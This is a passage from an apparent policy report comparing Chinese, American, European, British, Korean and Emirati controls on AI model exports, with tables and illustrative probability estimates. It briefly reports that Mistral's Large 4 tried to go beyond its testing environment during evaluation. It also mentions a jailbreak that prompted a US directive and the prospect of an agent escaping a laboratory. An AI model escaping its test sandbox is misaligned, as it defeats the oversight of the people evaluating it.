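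The controls exclude technology that is already public, so the weights of Kimi K3, which anyone can download, would not be controlled. But the National Law Review points out that a first release is not "already public", so a company that wants to publish the weights of a new restricted model would have to apply for an automatic licence. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that anyone yet knows what automatic licensing would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Neither the exclusion nor the automatic licence would be available for a prohibited technology, such as a model trained on core data.

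The exemption for hosted access is also narrower than it sounds. Many foreign customers use Chinese models on American clouds. Z.ai, for example, sells through Amazon Web Services. To offer a restricted model that way, a Chinese company would first need an export licence to move the weights to servers run by a foreign company, even though customers might see no difference from a service the Chinese company hosts itself.

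### Registration, and what followed the comment period

The new controls are still a draft, but Announcement 48 imposed an interim registration rule that took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies have to register with the ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export is already under way. The rule applies when companies transfer ownership abroad, license technology in China for use abroad, or pass into foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add cases.

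ChinaTalk finds no precedent for interim registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It also says the clause on foreign control effectively makes the Manus decision a general rule. Under the final catalogue, a similar takeover would need an export licence, even if the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

Registration requires only a filing, not the ministry's approval. The form asks for the recipient, the end use and the secrecy grade of the technology, so Beijing can learn who abroad is getting its companies' best technology before it decides how strict to be. This works much like Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. But companies decide for themselves whether a technology falls under the rule, which leaves gaps in what officials can see.

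On 22 October, an online account belonging to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed an open release and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had good reason to present the new procedure as easy. By ChinaTalk's count, no DeepSeek model exceeded 2 trillion parameters two days earlier, so the company may have registered because of its rankings or to be safe.

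The ministry stopped taking comments on 15 November and had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December (*China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, 2026). The previous revision took more than six months, from a draft on 2 January 2025 to a final version on 15 July (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, 2025). At the same pace, the AI controls would become final in late April 2027.

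Developers have already begun to change what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before launch. Moonshot took a similar step with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In early November the NDRC said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

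It is hard to tell how much of this the draft caused. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement, and had already carried out security reviews of the model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Alibaba already kept some models closed, and it can charge for access to its best model if nobody else can run it. The draft better explains what Tencent and Moonshot did, because a model without offensive skills is less likely to fall under the proposed ban on malicious-code technology. If they were trying to avoid that ban, an export rule has also changed what users inside China get.

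### How the American and Chinese measures differ

| | US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | China's draft entry on core model technology (October) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government controls | All access to two named models, hosted access included | Transfers abroad of weights, source code and other core technology |
| Trigger | A reported jailbreak of one company's product | Training computation, size or a global ranking |
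| Who is excluded | Foreign nationals, wherever they are | Recipients outside China, unless the exporter has a licence |
| Legal instrument | Private letter with immediate effect | Published catalogue, after a month of public comment |
| Stated reason | National security, without details | Preventing misuse, uncontrolled spread and loss of control |

The two measures both appeal to national security but have little else in common. The US directive cut off hosted access by nationality, while China's draft would leave hosted access open and license transfers of weights by destination. A German engineer in San Francisco lost access to Fable 5 in June under the directive, but a German engineer in Alibaba's Beijing office would seem to lose nothing under the draft, because the technology would not leave China.

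Chinese law has a version of the American idea of a deemed export. The law firm Pillsbury notes that China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 covered deemed exports as well as shipments abroad. Those rules belong to the dual-use regime, but the ministries chose a different instrument for AI models. Beijing also has other ways to stop people from taking knowledge abroad. The Straits Times has reported that it extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies. These curbs keep China's own experts in the country, whereas the American directive excluded foreigners from the work.

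The Chinese draft follows one part of the security argument more closely than the directive did, because it treats model weights more strictly than hosted access. A developer that hands over the weights can no longer see who uses the model, so a government worried about attackers has good reason to make this distinction. That reasoning does not explain why an open release, which gives the weights to everyone, would qualify for an automatic licence when a sale to one foreign hospital might not.

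Business interests better explain what the draft would allow and restrict. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies, following close behind the leaders, won trust and users around the world through openness, at the expense of revenue. Hosted access brings in some of that revenue. The draft leaves room for both open releases and hosted access. It would most restrict private transfers of core technology to foreign companies, which could create competitors.

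### Danger, property and leverage

The ministry's stated reasons are similar to the American ones. It warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. Some evidence supports this concern. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. At a conference in November, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would soon have enough cyber skill, and later enough biological skill, to do real harm.

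The cyber entries in the draft are therefore good evidence of a shared perception of risk. They would also be difficult to apply, because the ministries would license the discovery of flaws and ban only the technology for writing attacks, while a capable model may do both. Its developer would have to decide which entry applied.

The July talks suggest a different fear. Two of Reuters' sources said officials worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. Restricting exports of Chinese models addresses neither worry. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, drew a more natural conclusion when he said China needed its own Mythos.

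Danger explains the thresholds for frontier models less well. None of the three measures the damage a model could do to a hospital's network, and a model could enter the global top ten because it is cheap and popular. A model that falls from ninth place to eleventh because others improved is as useful to an attacker as before, yet on that test its developer could export it freely. A ranking does have a security rationale, because withholding a model achieves little once foreign substitutes are better. But a company's technology also loses commercial value when others overtake it, and the ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

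According to ChinaTalk, the controls on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters seem mainly intended to protect intellectual property, while the cyber and training-data controls are mainly about state security. The wording of the core-technology entry supports this, because methods for training a model more cheaply are trade secrets and are of little use for breaking into a power station. Analysts in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, also said that updating the catalogue was necessary both for national security and to prevent "the outflow of core technologies".

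China's leaders may not separate national security from commercial competition. In a 2020 speech that ChinaTalk quotes, Xi Jinping said that "intellectual property protection weighs on national security". A Chinese official who says that a control is for national security may therefore be sincere and still have a competitor in mind. This makes stated reasons weaker evidence for the convergence thesis, because US officials can use the phrase to mean the risk of a cyberattack while Chinese officials use it to mean the loss of a trade secret.

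The exemption for hosted access fits the property explanation, except that a competitor can still learn from a hosted model by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. American officials threatened in July to investigate and sanction Chinese companies for distilling leading US models, and China's commerce ministry called such sanctions groundless, according to a translation by Sinocism (2026). If Beijing feared that foreigners would distil Chinese models, it would have reason to restrict hosted access too, but it may think the best models to distil are still American.

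Bargaining is the other likely motive. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. ChinaTalk says the catalogue has in recent years listed technologies on which other countries depend, and calls it "a toolbox of weaponizable dependencies". A second ChinaTalk article, *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026), interprets the ministry's other October controls, on products such as tunnel-boring machines and drones, as a search for new leverage while other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), says the controls give China bargaining chips to match those of the United States.

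The timing is also suggestive. Beijing had suspended a set of controls it announced in October 2025, including those on rare earths, until 10 November 2026, less than four weeks after Announcement 48. It can evidently suspend controls as well as impose them. The ministry says the new controls are routine and not aimed at any particular country.

AI models are a weaker bargaining chip than rare earths because foreign companies can keep running the Chinese models they have already downloaded or switch to American ones. The battery technology entries added in July 2025 showed China's confidence that it led the world in that field, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. HK01 says the same about AI, but the best Chinese open-weight models were still trailing American ones in October. The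 leverage would come from the licensing procedure, because officials can go from issuing a licence in a day to taking three months without changing the rule.

Automatic licensing also makes the draft weaker evidence for the convergence thesis. Chinese companies would give up little if they could still sell hosted access and publish most of their weights. A government that expected to gain little from withholding its models might still accept such a mild rule, mainly to have it ready for later. If Beijing refused a licence for a model that foreigners wanted, that would be much stronger evidence that it was prepared to bear the same losses as Washington did in June.

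### Two rules with the same number

China proposed its controls four months after the June directive. Chinese officials may have copied the Americans or reached the same answer independently, and the timing alone does not show which. Two countries facing the same problem may independently adopt similar controls, but if the controls also share unusual details, one country probably borrowed from the other. Comparative social scientists call the difficulty of separating borrowing from independent invention Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. Societies that borrowed a custom from one another do not count as separate evidence of what causes it.

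The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations resembles that shared notation. ChinaTalk traces it to the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and a California law, SB 53. No released Chinese model had reached it by October, so Chinese officials probably did not choose it by studying which Chinese models were dangerous.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much we can learn from such a detail. Suppose officials working alone would have had a one in ten chance of choosing 10<sup>26</sup>, and officials borrowing from American rules an eight in ten chance. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, the probability of borrowing is now 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. But people tend to choose round numbers, so officials working alone might have been more likely to choose this one. If their chance was four in ten, the probability of borrowing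 falls to about 67 per cent. We learn much less from China's wish to license weights, because officials who feared the spread of a powerful model might do that with or without an American example.

All this concerns only the number used as the threshold. A government that had decided for its own reasons to control large models would still have needed a threshold, and could have borrowed a familiar one.

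The commerce ministry said that China had consulted "international practice" in drawing up its controls, and ChinaTalk links this phrase to the American threshold. The ministry used the phrase after remarking that all major economies restrict exports of AI, biomedical and solar technologies to some degree. It was claiming that China is doing what others do, which is useful in a trade dispute whether or not China copied an American rule. The ministry's answer does at least show that officials had looked at foreign controls, so their reasoning was not strictly independent.

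Chinese officials knew about the June directive. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, listed the American ban on foreigners' use of two AI models on 22 June, ten days after Lutnick's letter. Its 6 July issue listed the ban's withdrawal. But the draft looks less like the directive than like the Diffusion Rule, which also required licences for weights, set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempted models that anyone could download. If Chinese officials copied an American policy, it was one that the Trump administration had stopped enforcing 17 months earlier.

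China had already borrowed from the United States in its rare-earth rules of October 2025, which required foreign companies outside China to obtain Chinese licences for certain goods. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes this as aligning with the way American export controls apply beyond US borders. As Waltz's theory would predict, China adopted a legal technique that had worked for its rival and applied it to minerals, and the danger of the technology need not have been a reason for doing so.

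Some of the draft has no obvious American source. The threshold of 2 trillion parameters suits companies short of computing power, and the entries on minority languages and "core data" reflect concerns of the Chinese state. Chinese officials seem to have worked out these rules themselves, and the rules differ from the American ones. The ban on malicious-code technology is the best candidate for a case of two governments separately recognising the same danger, although both had heard about Mythos in April from the same American company.

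Beijing's next steps will be more informative than its actions so far. The United States has withdrawn its controls on hosted access and on weights, so China would have less reason to finish the catalogue if it were only imitating American policy. If the ministries adopt the catalogue anyway and use it to refuse licences on security grounds, the policy will be harder to explain as imitation. If the ministry instead suspended a final catalogue as part of a trade deal, that would suggest that leverage had mattered most.

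### What the US-China dialogue could achieve

The draft appeared while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and governance. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that they were also working on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In its answers on Announcement 48, the commerce ministry called for dialogue with all countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

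An incident channel would let one government warn the other that an agent had escaped from a laboratory, or ask whether an attack was deliberate. It would leave each free to decide who may use its companies' models. Joint controls, by contrast, would require the two governments to agree on which models were dangerous and whom to exclude, and each would need a way to check that the other kept its word.

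The American and Chinese governments might agree to exclude some users, such as criminal gangs that want AI to write new malware, but they could hardly agree on a list of trusted users. The June directive relied partly on the risk that Chinese military intelligence would use Anthropic's models, and officials in Beijing fear that the American government will use Mythos against China. Each government would make it a priority to exclude the other's armed forces. A joint ban on a few uses therefore seems more realistic than a joint system of licences.

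The ministry also promises extra support for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025. This resembles the American practice of giving trusted partners early access, but the beneficiaries will probably differ.

The weakest-link problem gives neither China nor the United States much reason to tighten its rules alone, but talks could lead to an agreement to tighten them together. The two governments would need a common measure, and the US threshold for its voluntary framework is classified. Training computation would be an easier starting point because both governments have put the same figure in writing, although BIS has since rescinded the American rule that used it.

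## What US allies and other smaller AI powers have done

Most states with an AI industry have developers well behind the American leaders, and many states have no developers. The convergence thesis is hard to test on these states, but they are the large majority of the cases it claims to cover. The thesis predicts that once models built in these states become dangerous enough, their governments will restrict who can have them. So far these governments have mostly focused on foreign models, either limiting their use at home or trying to secure their own access to them.

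### Europe's reaction to the June order

European politicians treated the June directive as a threat to Europe's AI supply. Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers, and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders joined the calls for sovereign AI. The immediate loss was probably small, since European administrations and critical infrastructure did not yet rely heavily on American models. Cyberdefence was the main exception. European defenders were already behind when the directive came, because the EU had obtained Mythos about two months after Anthropic first shared it with American organisations.

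The French AI and Digital Council wrote in June that the "kill switch", the remote shutdown of a service, had become a reality. It cited two earlier cases, Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and the loss of access to American digital services by Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Those measures targeted one country and one man, whereas the June order affected every ally at once. The Council still thought it unlikely that ordinary office software or cloud hosting would be shut down for long or on a large scale.

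It interpreted the order as part of the American effort to contain China, an effort that until then had relied mainly on chip controls. On this reading, Washington wanted to stop Chinese laboratories from training models on Fable's answers and producing another surprise like DeepSeek's in January 2025. Lutnick's directive cited national security but did not explain the threat, so this is conjecture. If it is right, France lost access because of the rivalry between the United States and China.

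The Council also questioned how dangerous the models were, saying that scientists were far from a consensus on the alleged danger. It complained that a doctrine of catastrophic risk had been revived, and it attributed this to large technology companies' strategy of keeping the most advanced systems in a few hands. It defended open-weight models because outsiders can audit them.

This is evidence against even the weakest version of the convergence thesis, that states able to judge frontier models see the same risks in them. But the Council only advises the government, and France's leading developer is known for its open models. In the same note, the Council also calls dependence on foreign models a "first-order vulnerability" when a country can lose access to cybersecurity models such as Mythos. The Council evidently believed the models were powerful, and mainly doubted that this justified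 withholding them.

As a remedy, it proposed that Europe develop its own frontier research, using part of the capacity of public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter. It also recommended that France recruit foreign engineers whom American restrictions had shut out of their work. It argued that data centres in France would give the country some bargaining power but would not stop the US government from switching off an American service.

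The European Commission has been less consistent about whether Europe should build frontier models. Its July action plan called for European ones. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, according to the German article *Cloud*. At the time, the Commission's tender for "gigafactories", very large data centres first conceived for training frontier models, was still open. Europe has not decided whether to be a developer or a well-protected customer, and those two roles give it different reasons to restrict AI.

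### Why a buyer might refuse a foreign model

Mistral's Arthur Mensch made a security argument for restricting foreign AI when he warned against letting Mythos scan French army code. Developments Today's *Europe's AI sovereignty debate reaches the defense stack*, based on The Decoder's reporting, says he was worried about dependence. Once an army has built its procedures around an outside system, that system may be very hard to replace.

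A scan also gives away information, because the army would have to let the model read its code and the model would list the code's weaknesses. A supplier with access to that list, or a government able to compel the supplier, would know where French systems were easiest to attack. Mensch was concerned with what a foreign supplier could learn from its customer, whereas export controls limit what foreigners can do with a model. France could trust a French model with code that it would never show to an equally capable American one, so this harm depends on the developer's nationality, contrary to one premise of the argument for convergence.

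Mensch had a commercial interest in the warning, because the armed forces ministry had already signed a framework agreement with Mistral. But his concern does not depend on that interest. Developments Today notes that the EU was negotiating at about the same time with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their best cybersecurity models. European officials wanted those models for defence and had reason to be careful about what information they shared.

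The European Commission (2026) addressed both dependence and disclosure in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, warning in the explanatory memorandum that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision". The title of William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* presents the Act as an answer to American bans, but the Commission published it on 3 June, nine days before the directive that seemed to confirm its fear of a cut-off.

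The EU Cloud and AI Development Act would sort public-sector cloud services into four levels of assurance. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out the requirements, and *Cloud* gives the share of government data that the Commission expects at the first three levels.

| Level | Main requirements | Expected share of government data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; a foreign-controlled provider must not be obliged to report unexploited flaws to a foreign government | 70% |
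| 2 | Operating staff in the EU as well; safeguards against foreign access to data and against foreign sanctions or trade controls | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with an exception for providers from countries the Commission has approved | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of its software | About 1%, the remainder |

The level 1 rule on unexploited flaws covers part of the danger of scanning army code. The drafters may have had China in mind, because Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government since 2021.

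Level 2 is more relevant to what happened in June. Lutnick's letter was a trade control, so an American provider at this level would need a way to keep serving European authorities despite such a letter. It could hardly promise to disobey, because Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties. William Fry says an American provider may have to significantly separate its European operations from the rest of the company. At level 3, an American company acting alone is shut out in practice, because the US claims legal authority over its data wherever it is stored.

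Public authorities would also have to consider how much bidders for cloud and AI contracts contribute to European technology, though the draft suggests giving this at most 15 points out of 120. None of the provisions that Inside Global Tech describes would restrict the export of a European model. The Act would push public bodies towards openness by requiring them to make software developed by or for them available for reuse.

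The Act is not yet law. Parliament's two rapporteurs, the members responsible for the text, presented a draft report on 11 November, and one of them warned that European systems run on technology that someone else can switch off. The draft is not yet Parliament's final position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* reports that the rapporteurs would extend the assessments to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and health. Some interested parties, most of them from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). A foreign government could call these rules protectionist, much as Europeans could suspect a commercial motive behind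 an American export control.

### Mistral publishes Large 4

In October 2026, European governments had a chance to restrict a powerful model built in Europe. Mistral announced Large 4 on 6 October and opened a preview through its own service. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October, according to Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight*. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reported that the weights came out on 29 October. CNA did not explain the two-day delay or mention any attempt by an authority to stop or limit the release. France's minister for digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, had welcomed the model the day it was announced and said she was proud of French innovation.

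Officials examined Mistral's model before its release. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reported that government authorities and cybersecurity experts would test a version with fewer safety restrictions. Mistral later said that tests with governments and companies had helped it improve the model. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported that the company also gave a specialised variant to selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense.

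This looks much like the preview of up to 30 days in the American voluntary framework. Mistral published Large 4 a little over three weeks after announcing it, but gave the weights to everyone. Officials did not object publicly, though they may have asked for changes in private.

Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It says that in its own tests, the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks. The refusals offer limited protection because users may retrain the model, which can remove them. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that after release "it's impossible to contain access". He had also told Reuters that the model tried to go beyond its testing environment, which he said the company had expected and prevented.

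The case for restricting Large 4 was nevertheless weak, because a French restriction would have prevented little harm if attackers could download an equally good model from a Chinese company. Chinese open-weight models scored higher on the general index that news.at cites. Mensch claimed that Large 4 beat Chinese models in some areas, including cyber, but didn't say which models or tests he meant. Mistral had been selling access to one Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, since August.

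A restriction would also have undercut Mistral's main selling point, that customers could not have its model taken away from them. The company, which had just raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, said that businesses and states should not have to depend on a closed supplier that could arbitrarily disable their cyberdefence.

France did nothing to stop Large 4, and the published rules of the two leading powers would probably have allowed its release too. Biden's Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models. China's draft controls models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and Large 4 has about 1 trillion. Only about 52 billion of those are active at a time. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, Mistral would have had to train it on some 320 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is far more text than developers normally use. Only the Chinese draft's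 threshold for models in the global top ten might have applied to Large 4, and an open release could then have qualified for an automatic licence.

The EU's own threshold for systemic risk is lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Mistral's Large 4 would reach it if trained on about 32 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this size. The AI Act's exemptions for open models would then not apply unless Mistral showed that the model posed no systemic risk. Mistral's documents do not give the model's classification.

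### What the export lists cover

A government could also have restricted Large 4 through export law. The EU keeps a common list of dual-use items in an annex to its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation. The version in force since November 2025 added quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips, but it has no entry for AI model weights. Britain and France also did not include model weights when they added their own controls on quantum and chip technology in 2024.

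The European list has no entry for frontier models. Its closest entries cover software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. A general-purpose model that is good at writing attacks probably falls outside that definition, because its developer designed it for many other tasks. A version trained specifically to write attacks might fall within it. China's draft has entries for malicious-code technology, somewhat like the European ones, and separate entries for frontier models.

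European law also excludes software and technology already in the public domain, meaning available with no restrictions on passing them on other than copyright. So even if the EU added an entry for weights, it would not normally cover a model that anyone could already download. Whether it would cover the first upload is less clear, because the Regulation counts making controlled technology available online to people outside the EU as an export.

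Governments can restrict an item even without an entry. Under the Regulation, national authorities can inform a company that an unlisted item may be meant for a weapon of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo, and the company then needs a licence. This power is similar to the one behind the "is informed" letter that Lutnick sent to Anthropic, but narrower. A member state can also require licences for unlisted items on grounds of public security. France used that power in 2024 for quantum and chip technology, and could have used it for model weights.

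The way states coordinate export controls explains part of the gap. Much of the European list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates dual-use controls and decides by consensus. Russia is a member, which has made it difficult to add new items since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. States that wanted to control quantum computers therefore coordinated outside the group and each changed its own law. They could do the same for model weights, but the first government to act would put its own companies at a disadvantage until others followed.

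### Britain tests other countries' models

Britain has contributed mainly by evaluating models. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models from several countries, but it relies on developers' cooperation and cannot itself block a release. The arrangement gives Britain early knowledge of what American models can do and gives developers some of the best cyber testing available outside the companies.

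Britain received no exemption in June, even though the institute had worked on Fable 5 before launch. The directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, so by its terms it applied to the institute's British staff. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these do not bind the American government and could not have overridden Lutnick's letter.

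In 2025 the British government announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to divide among several kinds of company. That is about a fifth of what Mistral raised in a single funding round.

Britain has a frontier developer on its soil, Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. British law could in principle cover technology that DeepMind's London staff send to California, and a British minister who feared a model could try to stop the transfer. No such attempt is publicly known. The government would be unlikely to start with that step because it depends on American companies for early access to their models, and Google could respond by moving the work elsewhere. Jurisdiction over researchers therefore gives a state some of the powers of a developer state, but using those powers might drive the researchers away.

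Britain has blocked the export of AI-related technology before. In 2022 ministers used the National Security and Investment Act to stop the University of Manchester from giving a Beijing company a licence for a vision sensor that processes images on the chip itself, citing its potential military use. This is some evidence that a state behind the frontier will restrict technology it considers dangerous. But the order applied to one Chinese buyer and left the university free to work with others. That is far closer to traditional export control than to the June directive, which excluded all foreigners.

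### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app because the company had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. The app returned in April after the company made changes. Several South Korean ministries also blocked DeepSeek on work computers. Italy's data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January, and at about the same time India's finance ministry told its staff not to use either ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. All these officials worried about what a foreign company might learn from its users, as Mensch did about army code.

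The South Korean government has mainly supported its own developers. In 2025 it chose five teams to build sovereign models and gave them access to chips and data, aiming for performance close to that of the best foreign models. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, which each lead one of the teams, published the weights of large models around the end of 2025. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to assess and manage the risks of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Diffusion Rule and the Chinese draft use the same threshold, but they use it to require export licences.

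In the United Arab Emirates, the state itself builds AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute, part of Abu Dhabi's government, has published the weights of its Falcon models since 2023. Because the government owns the developer, it could have kept the models secret without an export rule. It released them, probably because a newcomer gains more reputation from a model that others use than from a secret one.

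The Emirates have sought guaranteed access to American technology and accepted conditions in return. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, under security assurances agreed with both governments. In 2025 the US and the Emirates announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates committed to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. These commitments did not exempt them from the licence requirement for advanced chips in November's American rule. If the Emirates later restrict who may use models in those data centres, the supplier would have required it, though an observer might count it as convergence. The same could happen in any ally that buys access to frontier AI on American terms.

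| | Restricts foreigners' access to its own models | Restricts foreign models at home | Seeks assured access to foreign AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France and the EU | No known case; Large 4 is free to download | Italian order against DeepSeek; proposed limits on cloud services for public bodies | Yes, negotiations for early access to cyber models |
| Britain | No known case for models; blocked one vision-sensor licence in 2022 | No general ban | Yes, through memoranda and testing |
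| South Korea | No known case; several developers publish weights | Suspended new DeepSeek downloads for two months in 2025 | Mainly seeks to reduce dependence by building its own |
| United Arab Emirates | No known case; publishes Falcon weights | No general ban | Yes, in return for security commitments |

An essay in AI Frontiers proposes that smaller AI powers bargain together. The chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Britain has much of the capacity for testing models. The essay recommends joint purchasing and shared investment, as with the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several European governments built together. It cites the merger of two model developers, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, as a recent example of cooperation. Joint ownership would complicate controls, since a Canadian and a German minister might each claim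 a say over the merged company's exports and disagree about how dangerous those exports are.

### How much the lack of controls proves

None of these governments is known to have restricted foreigners' access to a domestically built model. This would be strong evidence against the convergence thesis if any of those models had been dangerous enough to restrict. If none was, the thesis and its rivals all predict the lack of restrictions.

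How strongly the absence of a restriction on Large 4 counts against the thesis depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous enough to warrant one. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the chance that a government restricts a dangerous model is 90 per cent under the thesis and 30 per cent under a rival theory, and that neither theory predicts restrictions on a harmless model. If Large 4 had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous enough, the probability of seeing no restriction is 91 per cent under the thesis and 97 per cent under the rival. Someone who started with even odds between the two would then give the thesis a probability of about 48 per cent. If Large 4 had certainly been dangerous enough, that probability would fall to about 13 per cent.

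Large 4 probably falls short of Mythos Preview in cyber ability. Chinese open-weight models were ahead of Large 4 in general ability, and Epoch's October estimate put the best of them at the cyber level of early 2026, before Mythos. No independent test of Large 4's cyber skill has settled the question, and a model can be better at hacking than its general score suggests.

The evidence does rule out a low threshold for controls. GLM-5.3 could already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and European authorities let Mistral sell access to it. If Large 4 is comparable, its release suggests that France does not impose controls on models of this strength. A defender of the thesis can set the threshold higher, for example at Mythos's level, but should then apply the same threshold to the next French model.

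These four countries are also under the same pressures, so their choices are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones. Most are American allies and buy American models, so their governments know that a harsh export rule might provoke retaliation from a supplier they need. They also have open-weight developers trying to win users.

### If one of these states builds a dangerous model

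Suppose that in 2027 the British institute and its European counterparts find that a new Mistral model matches Mythos Preview at hacking, and Mistral plans to publish the weights. American companies already sell something better, but no comparable open-weight model exists.

The convergence thesis predicts that the French government or the EU would stop Mistral from publishing the weights, or at least delay publication, within months of learning the test results, even though Mistral would lose customers. Hosted access might continue, since Mistral could still watch for misuse, but foreigners without approval would find it harder to obtain the weights. If the French government reads the test results, judges them sound and lets Mistral publish anyway, the thesis will have failed in a case where it should have held.

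On the account based on market position, France's choice depends partly on what attackers could already get. If they can easily misuse the better American models, France gains little by holding its own back and should leave Mistral alone. If American safeguards work well, published French weights would be much more dangerous than anything on sale, and France has more reason to restrict them. A second American cut-off would remove substitutes for Mistral's model and bring Mistral many foreign customers, so restriction would prevent more harm but also lose more business. The account gives a clear prediction only if someone estimates these effects first. It more firmly predicts that Paris would protect a French model that led the world, if only to keep an advantage.

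An explanation based on politics and institutions would predict different forms of control, and perhaps none at all. The Commission could use its AI Act powers to keep the model off the EU market for users of every nationality. France could use export law to stop the weights from leaving the EU, so a customer in Germany would have access but one in Switzerland would not. If the model came from London, Britain would probably begin with a private request to Google. Politics could also matter more than the test results. France elects a president in April 2027, and several of the likely contenders have called for sovereign AI. Suppose the next government restricted a model that its predecessor had been ready to release, with no new evidence of danger and no change in what foreigners could already get. Neither the risk nor France's market position would explain the change.

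## What nuclear technology, encryption and satellite imagery show

As far as published tests show, no American ally has built a model that matches Mythos at hacking, so nobody has seen what an allied government would do with one. But governments have made similar choices about older dual-use technologies. The United States was an early leader in nuclear technology, encryption and satellite imagery, and in each, other states gained their own producers and had to decide what those producers could export.

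The US government pressed at least some other governments to follow its rules in all three cases, so it is hard to separate the effect of a shared danger from the effect of American influence. But archives and published rules now show who wanted many of these controls, who resisted them and why, while nobody outside government knows as much about the AI decisions of 2026.

### How Britain lost American nuclear secrets and regained them

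The United States built the first atomic bombs with British help. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, each government promised not to pass information about the project to a third party without the other's consent. Most members of Congress did not know about that agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act barred sharing even industrial atomic information with other nations until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The current version of the clause, available on govinfo, allows exceptions but sets a similar condition for "Restricted Data", which is secret information about nuclear weapons and the material in them.

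In 1946, Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear information and made no exception for Britain, which had helped develop the atomic bomb. Lutnick's directive had the same effect 80 years later on the British officials who had tested Fable 5.

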